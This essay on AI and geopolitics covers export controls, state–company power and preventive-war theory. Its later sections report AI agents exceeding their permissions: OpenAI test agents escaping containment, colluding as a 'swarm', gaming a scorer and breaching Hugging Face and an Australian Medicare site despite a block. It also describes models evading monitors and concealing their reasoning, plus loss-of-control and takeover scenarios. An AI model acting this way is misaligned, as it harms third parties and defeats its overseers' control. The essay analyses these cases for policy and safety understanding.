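ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* makes a simple commercial version of this criticism. If AI is seen as unstoppable, anyone who asks what it costs or who is accountable for it seems to be resisting progress. The article compares this with the millennium bug, a fault in how computers stored dates. Some people described the bug as an approaching apocalypse, although engineers could find and repair it.

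In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025), a political scientist at Georgia Tech, attacks predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. He points out that AI companies profit from the excitement and defence contractors from the fear that China or Russia will win. Safety rules would also make it harder for new companies to compete with existing AI companies. Lindsay also finds contradictions in the last book by Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, who call AI both a key determinant of order and a force that destabilises indiscriminately. In logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay thinks such writing can justify any policy.

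The charge of contradiction is weak because a technology can both help decide which states are powerful and make relations between them less stable, as railways arguably did before 1914. The point about profit is a good reason to check what executives say, but their warnings could still be true. Some people also lose by giving such warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up a job at Anthropic in September 2026 to say that the company was gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* discusses his case sceptically.

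The philosopher Dan Williams, a more sympathetic observer, has doubts about how fast and how far AI will advance. But in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) says it would be wrong to dismiss predictions of superintelligence as charlatanism, because pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. Results from 2026 also make the predictions harder to dismiss. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* the day after its release. A year earlier, Lindsay had put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. Lindsay meant a single system that exceeds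 people in every area, so the proof does not refute the forecast, but it does show that the industry's claims have some substance.

Some AI sellers also deny that superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer urged the industry to rethink that assumption. The officer was implicitly reacting to Alpöge's announcement, before others had verified the proof.

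The critics are probably right that believing an AI race is inevitable can help make it so. A government that is sure its rival will never stop has little reason to stop either. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and found that governments invested more in AI and its supporting institutions when their leaders perceived sharper rivalry. The four countries had different aims but expanded similar powers, such as raising capital, directing industry and collecting information. Wang chose only countries that had expanded these powers, so the study cannot show what a government without a sense of rivalry would have done. But if perception does drive the race, people who can change leaders' perceptions have some influence over it.

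### What governments have been able to control

#### Export controls

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia soon designed a chip, the H800, that fell just within the limits, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model that made it famous in early 2025. Washington had extended the ban to the H800 in 2023. In 2025 it blocked another Nvidia chip made for China, the H20, and then allowed it again in return for a share of the revenue. These decisions showed that the government could control where chips went but did not always want to.

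The controls helped preserve the large American lead in hardware, but they have done less to keep capabilities from spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor call the controls a modest measure and estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available. The controls also push Chinese developers to improve on what they have. *Import AI 482* describes AscendGYM, a benchmark that Chinese researchers built so that AI can help write faster software for Huawei's chips. Its author, Jack Clark, co-founded Anthropic, which has supported strict controls.

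In 2026 the Trump administration also applied export controls to AI models. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had said that Anthropic's model Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, to the public, the administration barred foreign nationals from using either model. This forced the company to disable two of the world's most capable models, which is the best evidence so far for the second premise.

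The shutdown was temporary, and Anthropic introduced a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. A shutdown also works only on models that a company runs on its own computers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no government can switch off every copy.

#### Procurement and the dispute with Anthropic

Governments are also large customers, so they can influence companies by choosing what to buy. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude because it feared the government would use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk.

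The policy analyst Dean Ball told Persuasion that American law generally forbids the government to collect citizens' private data directly without a warrant, but that agencies can buy a great deal of personal data from commercial brokers. AI would let them analyse far more of it than human staff could. The company and the government could therefore disagree strongly about surveillance that was legal.

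Two courts applying different rules reached different results in disputes between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary and within its contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

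The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost a customer, and the Pentagon did not get the unrestricted version it wanted. The case supports the first premise, since people on both sides decided what the model would and would not do. It also shows that the company could build its own policy into a tool the state wanted to use, much as a bridge's designer can decide which vehicles will fit under it.

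#### China's direction of its firms

The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies. In November 2020 it stopped the public share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, soon after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

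The government has had more trouble directing how companies build AI. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. In August, the Financial Times reported that the attempts had failed for technical reasons, so DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia for training and postponed the model. Huawei's chips have since become more useful, at least for running models. In December 2026, DeepSeek said they were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

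#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

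It is too early to know whether the companies will meet these deadlines. The accord is voluntary, so compliance depends on the companies' concern for their reputations and on the threat of other government action. The cases of Fable 5 and the Pentagon contract make that threat credible. Auditors could give the government information that it now gets mainly from the companies. But an auditor's finding of danger does not by itself stop anyone from building the model, and the accord does not apply to Chinese developers.

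### Whether states or firms have the upper hand

Ian Bremmer has argued since 2021 that the largest technology companies are powers in their own right, because they make and enforce the rules in digital spaces that governments do not fully control. Raluca Csernatoni and colleagues reach a similar view from a more critical starting point. Traditional arms manufacturers mostly served their governments' strategies, whereas technology giants have independent influence because they control data, computing power, skilled people and infrastructure that governments need. Csernatoni leaves open whether these companies form an empire of their own or extend American power. Wang also finds that governments often have to work with such companies to carry out policy.

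The cases of 2026 suggest that governments and companies each hold some power over AI. A government can forbid a sale, exclude a supplier or have a model disabled, and no AI company has an army or courts to resist with. But the American government does not build frontier models. Companies usually know about a capability before the government does, and the government can hardly regulate a capability it does not know exists.

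The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

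Three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that British officials learned of the discovery from the United States and confirmed that it was new, that it was valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used by banks and online shops.

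Governments used to be ahead in this field. In 1974 IBM researchers found a powerful way of attacking codes, which the NSA already knew, and they kept it secret at the agency's request. Academics did not publish the method until around 1990. In 2026 the companies made the discovery and decided whom to tell and when.

Anthropic and OpenAI went to Washington first, as one might expect of American companies that depend on American law, and the government then briefed an ally. If the weaknesses prove useful to spies, the United States and its allies will have had the first chance to exploit or repair them. The companies have some power over their own government, but this episode does not show that companies now outrank states. To a rival such as China, they may look like part of the American state.

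### Control of each system and control of the whole

The main reply to the instrument objection is compatible with nearly everything in these cases. It is that each company may control its own models, and each government its own companies, without anyone controlling the total effect. Drivers in a traffic jam are in a similar position, because none of them can end the jam even though each can steer and brake.

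The second premise is ambiguous. It may mean that every AI system has someone who can stop it, which is largely true except for open-weight models and failures of control. Or it may mean that some person, or some group able to act together, can stop AI development as a whole. The first claim does not imply the second, but the instrument objection needs the second, because a state's position depends on what all its rivals do with AI as well as on what it does itself.

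Control over a dangerous AI capability can weaken quickly as the number of developers grows. Suppose that six companies could each release such a capability, and that each is 90% likely to hold it back, whatever the others do. The chance that all six hold it back is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With twelve companies, the chance falls to about 28%, so the capability is more likely than not to get out even though every company is cautious and fully controls its own product. Real companies watch one another, which can reduce the risk if they coordinate or increase it if one release gives the others an excuse. The cryptography announcement suggests that the number of developers matters, since two companies found weaknesses separately and neither could have prevented the other's discovery.

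People inside the industry describe the same problem. By September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed greater caution after Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*. None of their companies stopped developing AI. *Being Against Handoverism*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some AI developers want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop themselves. Executives and officials may both be making excuses, but governments have not held back either. RAND's commentary, which otherwise plays down AI's effect on geopolitics, finds no major power that seems to be hedging against AI.

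The reply therefore refutes the second premise in the sense on which the objection depends. It is consistent with the first premise, since people choose every step, and it does not rely on AI systems ever exceeding their instructions. As in the adoption game, free choices can together produce an outcome that nobody wanted.

A defender of the instrument view can answer that nobody controls the total effect of cars or international trade either, and we still call a car a tool. That is fair, but something can be a tool for each owner and still determine outcomes for everyone together. The defender can also cite Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of steamboats and slaughterhouses, where regulation ended a race among many companies. A government could do that because it had authority over all the competitors. No government has such authority over both the United States and China, so between states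 the second premise depends on whether rivals can restrain themselves together.

### Evidence that would restore the premise

Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, and the three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of them. For about 14 years, these states together controlled the total number of battleships they had, as well as each controlling its own. The treaty worked partly because battleships are easy to see and count. But competition moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited much less strictly, and Japan eventually withdrew.

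Comparable evidence for AI would be a case in which rivals gave up something valuable that they were able to build. Outsiders would need a way to verify that the rivals had given it up, and the restraint would have to last after one side saw a chance to gain by breaking it. A shared statement of concern would not be enough, nor would a pause by a company that had already fallen behind.

Anthropic and OpenAI showed joint restraint on a small scale when they decided to withhold their cryptographic methods. The two competitors gave up the prestige of publishing a major discovery, though they did not say they would stop developing the models that made it. The accord could provide a better test in 2027. If an auditor found a serious danger in one company's model and all six companies then held back models with the same capability, the second premise would look much stronger within the United States.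 Chinese developers would also have to hold back to restore the premise for geopolitics.

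## Whether AI systems act for themselves

Governments and companies that agree to restrain AI can keep their agreements only if their AI systems follow instructions. In 2026 some systems broke into computers that nobody had told them to enter, and officials began to speak of rogue agents. If those systems acted for themselves, AI is more than a tool in a much stronger sense than railways or hydrogen bombs were.

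### Four meanings of "more than a tool"

Someone who says that AI is more than a tool may mean that it has effects nobody intended, that people delegate decisions to it, that it pursues goals its makers did not give it, or that it bears moral responsibility for what it does. An AI system can have unintended effects and make decisions people delegate to it without having goals of its own or bearing moral responsibility.

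*AI as a Political Artefact* (Slavina, 2025) takes from the scholar Lucas Introna the example of a cash machine designed for customers who can see and read the screen and remember a code. If the machine offers no other way to use it, it excludes blind customers, even if nobody at the bank wanted to exclude them. The machine has no goals, and customers take any complaints to the bank.

The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without an operator's approval. People have delegated these decisions to it because a crew might react too slowly, but its goal is still the navy's. If the gun hit a friendly aircraft, investigators would question the crew, the commanders and the manufacturer.

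AI agents make it harder to distinguish means from goals. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It was still pursuing the user's goal, though by means the user had not chosen. A longer plan can include steps that look like goals in themselves, such as gaining access to more computers, even though the agent takes them only to finish its task.

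Having goals of one's own does not imply moral responsibility either. A two-year-old has goals of its own, but adults do not hold it morally responsible for pursuing them.

AI could determine geopolitics through unintended effects alone, but it would need goals of its own to be a new actor in world politics, alongside states and companies. An agent in Harari's sense may not meet that condition, because it makes its own decisions but they may still serve someone else's goals.

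### Individual, institutional and synthetic agents

In *AI and the future of IR*, the political theorist Toni Erskine asks what a machine would need to be morally responsible. Erskine starts from the agents that scholars of international relations already recognise. A moral agent can think about what it is doing, judge its reasons and act on that judgement, so others can give it duties and blame it for neglecting them. Most adults qualify, even though they reason imperfectly.

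Some institutions qualify too. An institution needs an identity beyond that of its members, a way to reach decisions that some or all of its members may not agree with, and a way to carry them out. It must also last and see itself as a unit. Most states and large companies meet these conditions. The G7, an informal group of rich democracies, does not, because it has no formal way to decide as one body. Erskine thinks institutions matter because a soldier can kill but only an institution can wage war, so blaming individuals alone leaves out part of what happened.

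An institution can be an agent without resembling a person. The political scientist Alexander Wendt wrote that "states are people too". A paper at the 2026 conference of the British International Studies Association (BISA) credits Wendt with showing that a state's agency is more than a metaphor. But it criticises later theorists who seem to think that a state must have human features, such as consciousness, to be an agent.

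Erskine's remaining category, the synthetic moral agent, is hypothetical. Such a machine would need "reflexive autonomy", the ability to examine and revise the rules its makers gave it and to act differently for its own reasons. The Phalanx cannot do this, and Erskine, writing before the events of 2026, found no machine that could.

Even a machine that passed this test might behave very differently from a person. Soldiers sometimes spare their enemies out of sympathy, or because they hope for the same treatment. Erskine expects that a machine would feel no pain and so would have neither motive. The goal of building weapons that are both fully autonomous and certain to obey the laws of war is contradictory, because a machine with reflexive autonomy could choose to break those laws.

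### Things that act without intending

Actor-network theory uses a much weaker idea of agency. Bruno Latour, one of its founders, gave the example of a hotel that attaches heavy weights to its room keys. Guests who ignored a polite request to leave their keys at the desk now leave them there, because the weight is a nuisance to carry. In this theory, the weight is an "actant", meaning anything whose presence affects what happens.

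Slavina applies the theory to software that helps NATO and the European Union plan operations and detect conflicts early. The software's designers choose the data and decide which errors to tolerate, so they influence what officials notice before those officials make a decision. Slavina treats such systems as actants without assuming that they are persons. Leese and Hoijtink (2019), in *How (not) to talk about technology*, similarly call technologies political agents because they affect political action, not because they have free will. In their view, agency comes from interaction. A drone strike, for instance, results from the aircraft, its software and a team on the ground working together.

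Actor-network theory can describe how people use a technology but has few means of explaining why they use the same one differently. Slavina imagines a military command that uses a system to act faster and a diplomatic agency that wants to be able to challenge the system's advice. The difference comes from what each organisation values. The theory also cannot easily show whether AI determines geopolitics, because it does not separate leaders' aims from the technology they use.

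### Who takes the blame

Critics can object that both accounts use the word "agency" too broadly. If a weight on a key is an agent, "agent" means little more than "cause". Leese and Hoijtink acknowledge that their claim may seem banal.

Loosely describing AI as an agent can also let people escape blame. Johnson warns in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* that people who treat AI as human-like, or rely on it too much, may lose their own sense of responsibility. People easily come to see machines as human-like. At one demonstration for military officers, a robot cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing its legs one by one. It kept dragging itself forward until the colonel in charge stopped the test because he thought it was inhumane.

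This objection is stronger against actor-network theory than against Erskine, who shares the worry. She denies that any present machine can share the blame, and warns that commanders may feel less responsible when a computer recommends a target. Her idea of institutional agency could still help an executive who wants to blame "the company". She answers that individuals remain responsible for their own part when an institution is also to blame.

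Even if AI systems have goals of their own, that would not excuse the people who run them. The law expects owners to control dangerous dogs because dogs have goals of their own.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test but intended to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

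The agents also worked together without permission. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, mostly from a single week, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they went. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

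OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day. It then locked away the research model and delayed some of its training.

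The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that the company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American ones were more restricted. Hugging Face thus used a product of its country's main rival against agents that an American company had lost control of.

Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June while researching public spending on health. It reached non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had blocked the agent, but it found a way round the block and "didn't accept no for an answer", according to LBC's *OpenAI agent hacked into Australian website in first known breach*.

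OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not tell the government until 10 September. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

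The Australian government spoke of "a rogue AI agent" but did not treat this as an excuse for OpenAI. It accepted 18 recommendations, including considering mandatory reports of AI incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. Kwon called the breach "accidental", a description that could be used to excuse the company at least as easily as "rogue".

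Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have broken into other organisations' websites. By August METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel's co-chair, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, spoke at the Security Council meeting in September amid warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. He said, "The dangers are real and imminent," and added that no member of the council could contain the threat alone.

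### Faulty tools or early actors

On one reading, these were accidents with a faulty tool. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first explained that its models had become "hyperfocused" on the test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. Developers have known about this kind of fault for years. In one famous case, a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling and hitting the same targets because that earned more points than finishing the race.

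OpenAI's findings mostly fit this reading. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Training had rewarded some forms of cheating and had not taught the agents to give up on tasks that seemed impossible. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the tendency to break into systems fell more than a hundredfold. But if 5% of runs went wrong before, for example, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 500 in every million.

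Others see early signs of an independent actor. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, criticizes the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. One of the investigators argues in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and may be the last.

The best evidence for this reading is that the agents adopted one another's goals. Some stopped working on their own tasks and instead gained access and gathered information for what they called the "swarm" or "collective". One agent held back from an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

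The swarm was not an institutional agent in Erskine's sense. Its members sometimes waited for one another's instructions, but they also ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work. Nor did the agents clearly show reflexive autonomy by revising the aims that training had given them. Those that refused were keeping to limits that OpenAI wants its models to respect, and those that cheated were doing what training had partly rewarded.

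The "accident" and "actor" readings also overlap, because a system could behave as an actor even if OpenAI did not intend it to. For example, a faulty training process could accidentally produce a system with its own goals. The table shows what would help determine whether this has happened.

| Test | A faulty tool | An independent actor | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has finished its task | It stops | It continues | Agents continued after finding the right answer, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject it |
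| Another goal conflicts with its task | It keeps to the task | It sacrifices the task | Some agents ended their own runs to get information for the others |
| Developers correct its training | The fault disappears in new situations too | The behaviour returns in another form, or when nobody is watching | None yet |
| People try to inspect or stop it | It resists only if its task requires that | It deceives or resists them to protect its goal | Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people |

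The evidence so far fits a faulty tool better than an independent actor, since almost everything the agents did served a test score. The main exception is the agents that sacrificed their own tasks, though they did so to help others pass the same test. The damage to Hugging Face was the same either way. The distinction matters more for the future, because an independent actor, unlike a faulty tool, might resist developers' attempts to repair it.

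Records of past behaviour cannot settle whether AI systems act for themselves. Investigators would need to give the same model different tasks, change its training and test how it behaves in conditions that appear unmonitored. METR has asked for outside experts to have this kind of access, including the ability to run the models and study their training data.

### Oversight and loss of control

Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may become less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak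 simulated test environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

These tests measured what models can do on request, not what they try to do unprompted, so they do not show that AI systems want to escape. But the results mean that people would find it harder to notice if a system did. The institute says that no other oversight method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

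Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. By that definition, OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents in July. The agents did things OpenAI had not directed, and OpenAI did not stop them for more than a week because it did not know what they were doing. Once it knew, it could still stop them. A lasting loss of control would require systems that can keep running on computers their developers cannot reach, or that can defeat every attempt to switch them off.

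*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could also lose control without any AI system escaping, by handing over so much of the economy, culture and government to AI that they could no longer take it back. Delegation and competition would be enough to cause this, even if the machines had no goals of their own.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence might rule all the others, but if the superintelligence escaped human control, it could become the ruler instead. In that extreme case, AI would be an actor in the fullest sense, and the aims of governments would no longer explain world politics. The incidents of 2026 are only weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

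Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) nonetheless reports that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think developers can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. Outsiders cannot test these models, but employees have little to gain from saying that their employer's best product is too dangerous to release.

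OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Its staff have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, because the model behind most of it was still internal to OpenAI.

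## The AI race and the risk of war between great powers

Models that companies keep for internal use also worry foreign governments, which can't tell how capable the models are or what their owners plan to do with them. Such uncertainty drives the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure. The political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 how a state that can't tell whether a rival is arming for defence or attack will assume the worst and arm too, which alarms the rival.

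Sarah Kreps thinks this dilemma is worse for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. States can count missile silos by satellite, but much of the progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily inspect. She makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection whose contributors disagree about whether a race for AGI endangers peace.

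### Why states fight when both would rather not

War is expensive, so two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why even rational leaders sometimes fail to find one.

The first is that states have private information and reasons to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not simply tell the Russians, who had no reason to believe it and could have used the details to prepare.

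AI could cause similar misjudgements. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI's abilities are imprecise, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a state can't bind itself not to exploit power it will have later. In a security dilemma, states distrust each other because they can't see each other's motives or because motives may change. A commitment problem can cause war even when each state understands the other perfectly.

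#### A worked example

Suppose a declining state and a rising state must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining state would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

War now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, fighting would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining state, so the rising state, which sets the terms, needs to offer it only 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is less than 1.3, so the declining state fights.

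War is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the rising state, so both states would have preferred a settlement that gave the declining state 1.4 and the rising state 0.6. But the rising state would have to hand over 0.4 in the second period, when 0.1 would be enough to prevent a war. The declining state can foresee this, so it doesn't believe a promise of 0.4.

| Declining state's chance of winning later | Cost of war | Value of war now | Value of the best peace | Result |
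|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | Peace |

In the second row, the decline is small enough for the state to accept it. In the third, war is as destructive as nuclear retaliation might make it. If peace then gives the declining state the whole first prize, it is worth at least 1 to that state, even if the state gets nothing later. With a later chance of 0.2, war stops being worthwhile once the state's losses from fighting exceed 0.4.

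#### Preventive war in 1914 and 1939

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. A stronger Russia could have pursued its aims in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, without attacking anyone, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders at first hoped that Russia would give way, but it made them more willing to risk war.

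A similar problem arises when states bargain over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin wanted to help defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to demand more. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains this kind of conflict as well as preventive wars and wars in which each side gains by striking first. Advanced chips pose a similar problem, because selling them to settle one trade dispute makes the buyer stronger in the next.

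### Whether fear of a rival's lead could cause an attack

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's causes of war create a significant risk of conflict before any state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem matters more. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rival would have almost no chance of winning a later war. In the essay's worked example, the rival would therefore fight beforehand unless war cost more than 0.4.

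Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars before, and that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous because of the island's chip industry.

An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models and the people who build them, according to Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection. The methods range from missiles to cyberattacks and assassination. States have used most of these methods against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges.

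#### Reasons for doubt

Leaders may not believe a decisive lead is possible. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes China will track American AI closely and competently, but reports that influential people there are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence.

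Doubt can prevent a war in the worked example. Suppose the declining state thinks that its later chance of winning will fall to 0.2 with probability *b* and otherwise stay at 0.7. The best peace is worth 1 + 0.1*b* + 0.6(1 − *b*) = 1.6 − 0.5*b*. War is still worth 1.3, so the state fights only if *b* is greater than 0.6. Leaders who think a decisive lead is merely possible will wait. A briefing that convinces leaders that AI will be very powerful may therefore also make an attack more likely, a problem for government advisers that Clark discusses in his newsletter Import AI.

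Sabotage may fail too. Cyberattacks might do too little damage, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, which Iraq was not when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless, though they don't rule it out if the alternative seems to be permanent domination.

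China might also not want to stop American progress. Some analysts think its leaders mainly want to copy American breakthroughs. If so, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy, and Mueller notes that espionage would serve them better.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and found the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits Fearon's account, since the state with the monopoly is the one about to lose relative power. It would also know what AGI can do, while a state that was behind would have to rely on a forecast. The nuclear precedent is mildly reassuring. While the United States had the only atomic bombs, some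 Americans called for preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Harry Truman rejected the idea.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage might also keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Schmidt had chaired the commission that concluded in 2021 that the United States must win the competition over AI. Four years later, the three warned that an American crash programme for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

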